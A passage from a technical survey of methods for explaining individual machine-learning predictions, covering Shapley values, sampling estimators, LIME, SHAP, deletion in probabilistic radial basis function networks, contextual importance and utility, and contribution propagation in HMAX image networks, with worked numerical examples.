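At (0, 0, 1), only three interactions are nonzero. The interaction for A1 alone is −1/4, because A1 = 0 is enough to rule out class 1. The interaction between A2 and A3 is also −1/4, because their mismatch is enough to rule it out too. These two add up to −1/2, but the actual change is −1/4, so the interaction of all three features is +1/4.

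Each interaction is then divided equally among its features, on the grounds that it would not exist without any one of them. This gives

A1: −1/4 + (1/4)/3 = −1/6

A2 and A3: (−1/4)/2 + (1/4)/3 = −1/24 each.

The contributions add up to −1/4, which is the actual prediction minus the average one. At (1, 0, 0), the same three interactions are each +1/4. A1 gets 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and A2 and A3 get 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24 each, for a total of 3/4. Removing one feature at a time gave totals of 0 and 1.5 on the probability scale.

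The definition of an unknown value changed over the years. In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009), Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja trained a separate classifier on each subset of features. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original classifier and averaged its predictions over the possible values of the missing features, treating every value as equally likely. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013), they accounted for some values being more common than others.

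Using the real frequencies of feature values, instead of treating all values as equally likely, can change the contributions a lot. Suppose a model adds 1 to a score if a patient has a symptom that occurs in 1% of patients. With equally likely values, having the symptom contributes +0.5 and not having it contributes −0.5. With the real frequencies, the contributions are +0.99 and −0.01, which better reflects how little we learn when a patient lacks a rare symptom.

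### The Shapley value

In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that dividing the interactions equally gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a group of players. Here the players are the feature values and the winnings are Δ of the full set. The contribution of feature i is

φi = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and s is the number of features in S.

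The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction from revealing feature i when the features are revealed in a random order. At (0, 0, 1), revealing A1 changes the prediction by −1/4 in the four orders where A1 is not last and doesn't change it in the other two, so its average is −1/6. Revealing A2 changes the prediction in only one order (A3, A2, A1), so its average is −1/24.

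Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the total change in the prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect when added to any subset get equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known, gets zero.
- Additivity: if the outputs of two models are added together, so are each feature's contributions.

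The first three conditions (efficiency, symmetry and dummy) are easy to accept as requirements for an explanation, but the Shapley value is not the only division that satisfies them. Dividing the total equally among all the features that ever make a difference also meets all three. At (0, 0, 1), this would give A1, A2 and A3 −1/12 each. Only additivity rules this division out. Additivity is convenient because the contributions for a forest can then be calculated tree by tree, but it is harder to defend as a matter of fairness.

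For an additive model, the all-subsets method and the one-at-a-time method agree if both use the same average.

### Estimating contributions by sampling

Exact calculation is expensive because there are so many subsets, and because each subset's effect is itself an average over every combination of the missing values. The 2010 paper avoids both costs with one sampling procedure. To estimate the contribution of feature i to the prediction for x, it repeats these steps:

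1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random replacement case w.
3. Build two mixed cases. Both take the features before i from x and the features after i from w. The first takes feature i from x, and the second takes it from w.
4. Subtract the model's prediction for the second case from its prediction for the first.

The average of these differences approaches the Shapley value as the number of samples grows. For example, to explain A1 at (0, 0, 1), suppose the order is A2, A1, A3 and the replacement case is (1, 1, 0). The mixed cases are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), with outputs of 0 and 1, so the difference is −1. In this example, one in six differences is −1 and the rest are 0, which gives the correct average of −1/6. Mixing two cases this way treats the features as independent of one another, so it is a form of marginal removal.

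The number of samples needed depends on how much the differences vary. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many features there are. The differences for A1 have a variance of 5/36, so about 9,200 samples are enough. The total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature.

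Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the procedure with eight kinds of classifier on 23 datasets. On artificial problems small enough to solve exactly, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and more than 10,000 gave estimates very close to the exact values. Models that had learned more needed more samples because their predictions varied more.

On a 2 GHz laptop, explanations with an error below 0.01 were almost instant for small datasets and took less than a minute for most larger ones. The exception was a 279-feature dataset on irregular heartbeats, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out that few people could make sense of hundreds of contributions anyway.

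The 2013 paper made the procedure faster by giving more samples to the features whose differences vary most. It also replaced random samples with a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly, though this helped less. The procedure could then calculate contributions in real time for models with a few dozen features.

The examples in both papers show that the method describes the model, whether or not the model is right. In one example, a neural network had overfitted data in which the features were unrelated to the class, and the explanations revealed the patterns it had wrongly learned. In another, the class was 1 if any of three conditions held, and two of the features had exact copies. The neural network used both the original features and their copies, while a set of decision trees used only one of each pair, so their explanations differed although the models were equally accurate.

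### Do contributions help people predict the model?

The 2013 paper also reports an experiment with 122 computer science students. Each student saw seven examples with a model's predictions and then had to predict the model's output for four new cases. They had eight minutes and could use only pencil and paper. In a second round, each of the seven examples also came with its feature contributions.

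In one task, the model predicted how often a cricket chirps from the cricket's length, the humidity and the temperature, but only temperature mattered. In the other, it predicted the percentage of insects killed from the type and amount of insecticide and the temperature, but temperature was irrelevant. Fifty-six students did the same task in both rounds, and 66 switched.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors, with lower ranks for smaller errors. The table shows the average ranks.

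| Group | Task | Without contributions | With contributions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 | 0.00023 |
| Switched, first-year students | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 0.0000064 |
| Switched, first-year students | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 0.015 |
| Switched, fourth-year students | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 0.049 |
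| Switched, fourth-year students | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 0.012 |

Students in every group made smaller errors when they saw the contributions. This is better evidence than a survey of which explanation people prefer, because the students had to use what they had learned about the model. Switching tasks rules out remembered answers as the cause, but contributions always came in the second round, so practice at this kind of puzzle may account for some of the improvement. The smallest p-value is also too small for a paired test on 28 people, which suggests that the test counted each person's four predictions separately.

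Participants could also read much of the answer to the cricket task directly from the contributions. Length and humidity had contributions of exactly zero in all seven examples, and the number of chirps was always 112 plus the contribution of temperature. The insecticide task was closer to real use because the contribution of insecticide A varied between examples, and the first-year students improved less on that task. Neither task compared different kinds of contributions. The cricket model was additive, so removing one feature at a time would have produced the same numbers. The experiment supports showing people contributions, but not the all-subsets method in particular.

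### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite the 2010 paper as earlier work on changing a model's inputs, but their own method, LIME, does not use the Shapley value. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one case:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Switch off random selections of these parts and record the classifier's output each time.
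3. Give each of these samples a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few parts, and report its coefficients.

The choice of weights in step 3 can determine the explanation. In the "1 OR 1" example, if "off" means 0, all four combinations are sampled equally often, and a sample's weight is multiplied by a for each input switched off, then each coefficient is a/(1 + a). Both coefficients are 0.5 when a = 1, which ignores distance, and about 0.09 when a = 0.1. The more closely LIME focuses on the original case, the closer it gets to the empty explanation produced by removing one input at a time.

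LIME became popular partly because it exposed models that were right for the wrong reasons. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students suggested that the classifier might be using snow, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted the classifier. Seeing the same photographs a second time may have helped the students, but it probably doesn't explain such a large change.

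Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined the two lines of work under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. They proved that only the Shapley value has three properties: the terms add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature's effect stays the same or grows in every context. The last property, called consistency, replaces additivity and is easier to defend.

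SHAP's main practical addition was Kernel SHAP, which calculates Shapley values by linear regression. It looks for contributions φi such that the effect of each subset is as close as possible to the sum of its features' contributions. The empty and full sets must match exactly, and every other subset of s features gets the weight

(n − 1)/[C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, subsets of one or three features get a weight of 1/4 and subsets of two get 1/8. LIME's weights keep falling with distance from the original case, but these rise again for the subsets in which nearly everything is missing. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in economics in 1988.

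With three features, all six subsets between the empty and full sets get the same weight. At (0, 0, 1), the best-fitting contributions are again −1/6, −1/24 and −1/24. They fit poorly for A2 and A3 together, whose contributions add up to −1/12 but whose combined effect is actually −1/4.

Regression is more efficient than the 2010 procedure because each prediction helps to estimate every feature's contribution, not just one, but the contributions mean the same thing. As Sarpong and Commey point out, Kernel SHAP normally fills in missing features from a fixed set of reference cases, so it still assumes that features are independent.

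### Faster Shapley values

The exact calculation remains hard in general, and much of the work since 2017 has aimed to improve estimates. One common improvement is to evaluate each subset together with its complement, the set of all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the Shapley value depends only on the differences f(S) − f(complement of S), so anything the two values have in common doesn't affect it. The paper's method, OddSHAP, fits a model to these differences alone, including the most important interactions among three or more features.

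The table shows the mean squared error of several methods with about 100 evaluations per feature. Permutation sampling is close to the 2010 procedure, and LeverageSHAP is Kernel SHAP with a better choice of subsets. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the evaluations and corrects for the trees' errors.

| Data (number of features) | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
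|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a language model (14) | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Estate (15) | 0.0053 | 0.00034 | 0.000013 | 0.00000051 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES (79) | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (101) | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

On NHANES, permutation sampling has about 60 times the error of OddSHAP. The squared error of plain sampling is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so permutation sampling would need roughly 60 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP.

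All these methods choose their subsets without using the results so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of subsets to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. Making that choice takes time, so the method is worthwhile only for slower models. In the paper's tests, it beat the other methods when each model evaluation took at least about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough.

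Estimates have no guarantee of accuracy, and until recently nobody could check them for neural networks of realistic size. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that calculates upper and lower bounds certain to contain the exact value. The program splits the subsets into those with and without a particular feature, calculates bounds on the effect in each group, and keeps splitting until the bounds are close enough. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it can handle far more subsets than earlier exact methods.

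Decision trees are much easier, because each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. TreeSHAP uses this to calculate exact values quickly, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made it up to ten times faster on an ordinary processor. The newer method writes the Shapley value as a feature's average effect when every other feature is known with probability p, averaged again over all values of p from 0 to 1. At (0, 0, 1), learning A1 changes the prediction by −1/4 unless A2 and A3 are both already known, so its average effect for a given p is −(1 − p²)/4. Averaging this over p gives −1/6 again. In trees, eight values of p are enough to make the result as precise as the computer's arithmetic allows.

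The new version is now part of XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree models. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further speedup of about five times on graphics processors. Even with these speedups, the usual form of TreeSHAP can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions. It fills in missing features using the number of training cases that went down each branch, and the two trees can have different branches.

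### One number for many questions

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and the average may not match its effect in any of them. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1, measured from a patient with neither. This is the average of +5, the effect of a symptom on its own, and −3, its effect when the other symptom is present. If the cough went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5, though a doctor who reads "cough: +1" might expect it to fall.

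The effects can also cancel completely. If the score for both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, each symptom would get a contribution of (5 − 5)/2 = 0, even though losing either one would raise the score to 5. The same thing can happen when contributions are measured from an average. If all four combinations are equally common, it happens when the score for both symptoms is 3⅓. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore overstate their result when they say that any effect a feature has on the output will show up in its contribution. Their conditions guarantee only that a feature with no effect gets a contribution of zero.

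Defenders of the method reply that choosing a single question is worse. Removing features one at a time measures only the effect of removing each feature while all the others are present, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example shows how much that can miss. Lundberg and Lee add that any other way of giving each feature one number must break one of their three properties. They also asked 30 people to divide the credit for the sickness score, and 52 people to divide the credit in a story where three men won $5 because their best score was 5 (the others scored 4 and 0). The Shapley values for the second story are $3, $2 and $0. In both cases, the most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

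These replies make a good case for the Shapley value as a way to divide credit, but they don't show that the user needs credit divided. People may well find +1 and +1 a fair division of a score of 2 and still be wrong about what happens when the cough goes away.

The division also depends on what counts as one feature. At (0, 0, 1), the value of A1 and the mismatch between A2 and A3 are equally good reasons for class 0, but A1 gets −1/6, while A2 and A3 together get only −1/12. If A2 and A3 were replaced by a single feature that recorded whether they match, A1 and the new feature would each get −1/8.

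Reporting the interactions before dividing them would avoid much of this. At (0, 0, 1), the list would be −1/4 for A1, −1/4 for the pair, and +1/4 for the overlap, which shows both reasons and that either is enough. With more features, such lists quickly become too long to read. As a compromise, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* proposes grouping features that interact strongly and giving each group one number. In the sickness example, fever and cough would form one group with a contribution of +2. That number is accurate and doesn't suggest that the cough is a separate cause, but the doctor can't tell from it that curing the cough alone would make the score worse.

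## Exact removal in probabilistic radial basis function networks

The one-at-a-time and all-subsets methods both require a classifier's prediction when some features are unknown. Most classifiers can't compute this, so the methods average predictions over replacement values. A probabilistic radial basis function network can compute it directly, because it models how the features are distributed as well as how they relate to the class. Robnik-Šikonja, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) adapted both methods to this network, for what they call "an equivalent and more efficient use". The adapted methods are clearly more efficient, but they can give quite different contributions from the originals.

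### Classes made of shared clusters

The network describes the data as a set of clusters, or components. Each component is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. Like the units of an ordinary radial basis function network, it responds most strongly to inputs near its centre, but here the response is a probability density. The classes share the components and use them in different proportions. If π_kj is the share of class k that comes from component j, the density of class k at the input x is

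p(x | class k) = Σ π_kj · p(x | j),

where the sum runs over the components. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the class:

P(class k | x) = P(class k) · p(x | class k) / Σ P(class l) · p(x | class l),

where the sum runs over all the classes l.

Sharing keeps the network small. With ten features and three classes, a separate set of five components for each class requires 300 means and variances, while one shared set of five requires 100. Dybowski (1998), in *Classification of Incomplete Feature Vectors by Radial Basis Function Networks*, expects separate sets to fit each class better, but points out that the shared set may be accurate enough. He also writes the class probability in a form that makes the network structure visible:

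P(class k | x) = Σ w_kj · P(j) · p(x | j) / Σ P(j) · p(x | j).

Here P(j) is the share of all cases that come from component j, and w_kj is the share of that component's cases that belong to class k. The prediction is therefore an average of the w_kj that gives the most weight to the components closest to x.

### Deleting a factor

Most of the savings come from a restriction on the components. If the features are independent of one another within each component (a "diagonal covariance"), the component's density is a product with one factor per feature:

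p(x | j) = p(x1 | j) × p(x2 | j) × … × p(xn | j).

To remove feature i, we integrate over all its possible values. In each component j, only the factor p(xi | j) depends on xi, and it integrates to 1 because it is a probability density. Removing the feature therefore means deleting its factor from every component and changing nothing else.

For example, suppose a network for one disease has two components, A and B, each covering half of all patients. The disease affects 90% of the patients in A and 20% of those in B. One patient's two measurements have these densities:

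| Component | Share with the disease | Density at x1 | Density at x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first measurement is more typical of A and the second is more typical of B. When both are known, the components have weights of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability of disease is (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.12)/0.2 = 0.48. The other three predictions use the same numbers.

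| Known features | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| x1 only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| x2 only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Removing one feature at a time gives contributions of 0.48 − 0.30 = +0.18 for x1 and 0.48 − 0.76 = −0.28 for x2. The Shapley values are +0.195 and −0.265, which add up to 0.48 − 0.55 = −0.07.

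Deleting features one at a time takes one new prediction per feature, instead of one for every replacement value. Each new prediction is a short sum, because the network has already calculated all the densities for the original prediction. Deletion also avoids dividing numerical features into intervals.

The all-subsets method still has to consider every subset, but each now requires one small calculation instead of an average over many replacement cases. If there are too many features for a full search, an analyst can still sample random orders, but no longer needs to draw random replacement values. Robnik-Šikonja and colleagues demonstrated the adapted methods on several artificial and real datasets, using charts to explain single predictions and the effects of whole features and their values.

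Removal is exact even if the features are correlated within a component. Dybowski uses the fact that any marginal of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so we only need to drop the feature's entry from the component's mean and its row and column from the covariance matrix. The computation takes longer when features are correlated, because each subset of features needs its own matrix calculation.

Dybowski, who worked in intensive care at St Thomas' Hospital in London, wanted to classify cases with missing measurements, not to explain predictions. He warns against the common practice of replacing a missing value with its expected value. Suppose half of all patients are healthy, with readings near 0, and half are ill, with readings near −1 or +1 equally often. The expected reading is 0, so filling it in makes a patient look almost certainly healthy. Leaving the reading out gives the correct probability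 of 50%.

Deletion is exact only with respect to the network's own model of the data. If the Gaussians describe the patients badly, deletion still gives the network's output for an unknown value, as a faithful explanation requires, but that output may be a poor guide to real patients.

### Two answers for the same feature

Dybowski also proves that deleting a feature gives the same result as averaging the network's predictions over that feature's distribution given the remaining features. Deletion is therefore conditional removal, as in a Bayesian network, whereas the general methods use the feature's overall frequencies, which is marginal removal. The two kinds of removal agree if the removed feature is independent of the others in the data as a whole. Independence within each component isn't enough, because knowing one feature often reveals which component a case belongs to, and therefore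 what the other features are likely to be.

As an example, suppose a network has two equally common classes. Class 1 is a single component centred on (1, 1), and class 2 is a single component centred on (−1, −1). Both components have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each feature. The natural log odds of class 1 are 50(x1 + x2), so at the input (1, 1) the network gives class 1 a probability of almost 1.

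If we delete x1, the log odds fall from 100 to 50, but the probability is still almost exactly 1, so the contribution of x1 is about 0. If we instead replace x1 by its overall values, half of the replacements are near 1 and leave the probability at 1. The other half are near −1 and produce inputs close to (−1, 1), which is equally far from both centres, so the probability there averages 0.5. The average over both halves is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which gives x1 a contribution of 0.25. The same is true of x2.

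Replacement shows that the network uses x1, so it seems to explain the prediction better. But the 0.25 depends entirely on inputs near (−1, 1), where there are practically no data. The probability of class 1 also changes abruptly there, from 99.3% at (−0.9, 1) to 0.7% at (−1.1, 1). Deletion avoids such inputs, but it assigns x1 no contribution, because x2 alone determines the class.

The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of removal. With one component per class, this network is a naive Bayes classifier, so its log odds are additive. Deleting x1 lowers them by 50, or about 72 bits, and deleting x2 does the same. On this scale, deletion assigns each feature exactly the evidence it contributed. Replacement assigns x1 about 143 bits, nearly all of the total, because an average probability of 0.75 corresponds to only 1.6 bits. When classes have several components, the log odds are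 no longer additive, and deletion can miss redundant features on this scale too.

The all-subsets method gives each feature 0.25 with either kind of removal. With deletion, the first feature to become known raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing, whereas with replacement each raises it by 0.25. This agreement is a coincidence of the example. If we increase the standard deviation of x2 from 0.2 to 1 and leave x1 as it was, the log odds become 50·x1 + 2·x2, so for any realistic value of x1, the value of x2 makes practically no difference to the answer. Replacement therefore gives x2 a contribution of 0 and x1 a contribution of 0.5. With deletion, knowing only that x2 is 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, because x2 helps predict x1, and the Shapley values are 0.19 for x2 and 0.31 for x1.

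Deletion and replacement are therefore both meant to show what the classifier would predict if a feature were unknown, but they do not give equivalent numbers. Deletion does this in the way that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered ideal in 2008 but impractical for most classifiers. It is the better choice for finding out what the network would have predicted without a test result. Replacement is better for finding out whether the network relies on that result, but users should check how realistic the replacement cases are.

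According to the documentation of Robnik-Šikonja's software, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, the one-at-a-time method "might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model". The two-component network shows that deletion makes this more likely.

### Importance as a range

Another method from the 1990s used a different kind of radial basis function network and measured how far a feature *could* move the output. Kary Främling developed it for decision support, where a program recommends an option based on several criteria and has to justify the recommendation. Främling and Graillot (1995), in *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, applied a network called INKA (Interpolating, Normalising and Kernel Allocating) to choosing locations for projects with an environmental impact. According to Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility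 in Python*, the radial basis function network in his 1996 work had its lowest and highest outputs at or near the centres of its units, and INKA's output could not overshoot its proper range. This made it easy to find the range of possible outputs.

The method gives each feature two numbers. Let Cmin and Cmax be the lowest and highest outputs that the model can produce when feature i varies and all the other features keep their values. Let absmin and absmax be the lowest and highest outputs possible overall, which are 0 and 1 for a probability. Then

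contextual importance = (Cmax − Cmin)/(absmax − absmin)

contextual utility = (f(x) − Cmin)/(Cmax − Cmin).

Importance measures how much of the output's full range the feature controls in this case. Utility measures how favourable the feature's current value is, from 0 for the worst possible value to 1 for the best.

*Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) gives the example f = (√x1 + x2²)/2, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (0.1, 0.2), the output is 0.178. Varying x1 moves the output between 0.02 and 0.52, so x1 has an importance of 0.5 and a utility of (0.178 − 0.02)/0.5 = 0.316. The importance of x2 is also 0.5, but its utility is only 0.04. Both inputs therefore have unfavourable values, especially x2.

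A contribution compares the present output with a starting point, while importance depends only on the extremes. The two differ most for an average case. In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) tested the function 0.4x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.1x4 with every input at its average of 0.5. The Shapley values were all approximately zero because the output was exactly average. The importances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all the utilities were 0.5. Främling compares this to a student's average grade, where importance is a course's credits and utility is the grade, so an average grade in a large course doesn't make the course unimportant.

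His conclusion that contributions are inadequate for explaining predictions goes too far. Zero is the correct answer if the question is what moved this case away from the average. But a loan applicant who wants to know which changes could matter most would learn nothing from four zeros, and could learn it from importance instead.

Importance has its own weakness, because it ignores how common the extreme values are. A value that one person in a thousand has counts as much as one that half of all people have. This makes importance sensitive to small changes in a feature's range. In the two-component network at (1, 1), if x1 ranges from −1 to 1, the probability of class 1 varies between 0.5 and 1, so x1 has an importance of 0.5. Widening the range to −1.1 to 1.1 lowers the minimum probability to 0.007 and raises the importance to 0.99.

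Främling argues that unrealistic inputs are not a problem if the model's output can't go outside its proper range. However, a bounded output only guarantees that importance stays between 0 and 1. The two-component network's probabilities always stay within that range, yet the 0.99 comes from an input unlike anything in its data. For models whose output can go out of range, Främling suggests using only inputs close to the training cases, which would also help with models whose output can't.

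The method also fails when features are redundant and it varies them one at a time. Främling (2022), in *Contextual Importance and Utility*, includes a table for the logical OR of two inputs. At (1, 1), both importances are 0 and both utilities are undefined (zero divided by zero). His claim that the method is guaranteed to be faithful is true only in a narrow sense. The zeros are correct in that changing either input alone has no effect, but a reader could easily conclude that neither input mattered.

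The method allows groups of features, which Främling calls intermediate concepts. Varying both inputs of OR together gives the pair an importance of 1. In his iris example, a flower that the network classified as *virginica* had importances of 0.638 for petal length and 0.448 for petal width. Together, as "petal size and shape", they had an importance of 0.903. Unlike contributions, importances need not add up. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, so each feature in a redundant pair will still score zero if nobody has grouped them.

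To compare the method with Shapley values, Främling later combined the two numbers into a signed one:

contextual influence = importance × (utility − reference utility).

The reference is usually 0.5, the middle of the feature's range. At (1, 1) in the two-component network, with x1 and x2 each ranging from −1.1 to 1.1, each feature has an influence of about 0.5. The influences add up to about 1, but the two features together raised the probability by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. Contextual influence has a sign, like a contribution, but it doesn't divide the prediction among the features.

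### Forgotten and revived

Främling first presented the idea in 1992 and published the full method in 1996. Most researchers at the time were extracting rules from neural networks, and the method "seems to have passed unnoticed", according to *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*. The next paper about it appeared in 2019. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (2020) presented its results as charts and sentences. Versions for R and Python followed, for images as well as tables. By then the method worked with any model. The Python version estimates each range by trying the feature's lowest and highest values along with random ones, using 100 samples by default.

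In Främling's 2023 experiments, this procedure gave nearly the same result every time, while estimates of Shapley values and LIME's coefficients varied between runs and, for average cases, could even change sign. Repeatable results can still be wrong. If the output has a narrow peak between the two ends of a feature's range, 100 samples may miss it on every run.

One of the test cases was Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy on the *Titanic*, to whom a random forest gave a 63.6% chance of survival. His age had an importance of 0.637 and a utility of 0.899. Främling suggests that Shapley values over-emphasised age, at 0.749, but the values in his table are no evidence of this. They add up to 0.754, whereas on the probability scale their sum should equal the prediction minus the average prediction, and so cannot exceed 0.636. They must be on another scale or contain an error.

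In the 2024 paper, Johnny D appears with a new random forest, which gave him a 61.0% chance of survival. Främling displays the results as a "potential influence" chart. Each feature has a transparent bar for its importance, and a solid bar covers part of it according to the feature's utility. The uncovered part shows how much a better value could raise the prediction. His chart showed that having one sibling aboard instead of none could improve his chances. In the 2023 forest, having no siblings had a utility of 0.992, almost the best possible value. The two forests made similar predictions for him but differed on the effect of siblings, so neither chart is good evidence about what would have saved him.

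*Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022), a study of homicide prediction, used only importance because utility ranked the features identically in preliminary tests. The two rankings can differ, however. In the 2023 Johnny D example, age had the highest importance, while the port where he boarded had the highest utility (1) and the lowest importance (0.074). Without utility, a reader can see which features could change the prediction but not whether their current values are favorable or unfavorable.

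## Contribution propagation in hierarchical image networks

The radial basis function networks described so far had few enough inputs that an analyst could remove or vary each one. An image network may have several layers of units and one input per pixel, which is 65,536 inputs for a 256-by-256 image. In 2013, Landecker and colleagues published contribution propagation, a method for explaining such networks' predictions without removing inputs. It starts from the contributions to the final classifier, which is additive, and divides them backward through the layers until every pixel has a share.

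### The network

Landecker and colleagues used HMAX as their example, a family of image networks that began as a model of object recognition in the brain. Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published it in 1999 without a name, and according to Georgetown University's Maxlab, a commentator dubbed it "Hierarchical Model and X". Researchers still compare newer brain-inspired networks with it, as in *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025). Landecker and colleagues based their version on the one that *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007) compared with human vision.

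The network's four layers alternate between matching patterns (S) and pooling the results (C). The letters stand for "simple" and "complex", after two kinds of cell in the visual cortex.

| Layer | What each unit does |
|---|---|
| S1 | Compares an 11 × 11 patch of pixels with an edge pattern (8 orientations, 2 phases, 4 scales) |
| C1 | Keeps the largest S1 response in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, over both phases |
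| S2 | Compares a 7 × 7 neighbourhood of C1 units, at all 8 orientations, with a stored pattern |
| C2 | Keeps the largest response to one stored pattern, anywhere in the image and at any scale |

The S units are radial basis function units with response exp(−β‖x − P‖²), where β is 1 in the first layer and 5 in the third. The maximum in the C layers makes the network tolerant of movement. If an edge shifts slightly, a different S1 unit responds to it, but the largest response in the neighbourhood stays about the same.

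The S2 patterns are copies of C1 responses to patches of the training images. With 1,000 stored patterns, the C2 layer turns each image into a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear support vector machine then classifies the image using a weighted sum of these numbers. Landecker and colleagues left out the constant that such a classifier usually adds, so the contributions account for the whole score.

### The objection to sampling

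Methods that treat a classifier as a black box have to sample from an exponentially large set of possible inputs, and Landecker and colleagues did not want their explanations to depend on which samples they drew. Sampling also requires too much computation. In the worst case, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling procedure needs about 65,000 samples per feature, with two predictions per sample. Explaining one image with 65,536 pixels would then take more than eight billion runs of the network. Even a thousand samples per pixel would require 131 million runs.

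This objection is much weaker against removing one feature at a time. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method varies one feature and keeps the others fixed, although Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, describes it as keeping one fixed and varying the others. The computation it needs therefore grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, and removing whole patches reduces it further. A better reason to avoid the method in HMAX is that the network takes maximums. If two places in an image match a stored pattern equally well, removing either one leaves the maximum unchanged, so both score zero.

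Contribution propagation needs only one run of the network and one pass back through it.

### Dividing the credit

The units that take a given unit as an input are its parents. The method gives each unit a share in each of its parents, meaning the fraction of the parent's value that is due to that unit. Then

contribution of unit i = Σ (share of i in parent j) × (contribution of parent j),

where the sum runs over the parents. For example, suppose a unit has a share of 0.73 in a parent that contributed 2 and a share of 0.5 in a parent that contributed −1. Its own contribution is 1.46 − 0.5 = 0.96.

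Landecker and colleagues require every share to lie between 0 and 1, and the shares of all the inputs to one parent to add up to 1. The contributions in every layer therefore add up to the same total, the classifier's score. Three rules complete the method:

- Linear classifier: a C2 unit's contribution is its value times its weight.
- Maximum: the largest input gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. If r inputs tie for the largest, each gets 1/r.
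- Radial unit: the share of input i is exp(−β(xi − Pi)²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the unit's inputs.

The radial rule assigns more of a unit's contribution to the inputs closest to their targets. For example, suppose a radial unit with β = 1 has two inputs, one exactly on target and the other at a distance of 1. Their closeness factors are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37, which add up to 1.37, so their shares are 1/1.37 = 0.73 and 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. If the unit's contribution is 2, the inputs receive 1.46 and 0.54.

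### Credit for a mismatch

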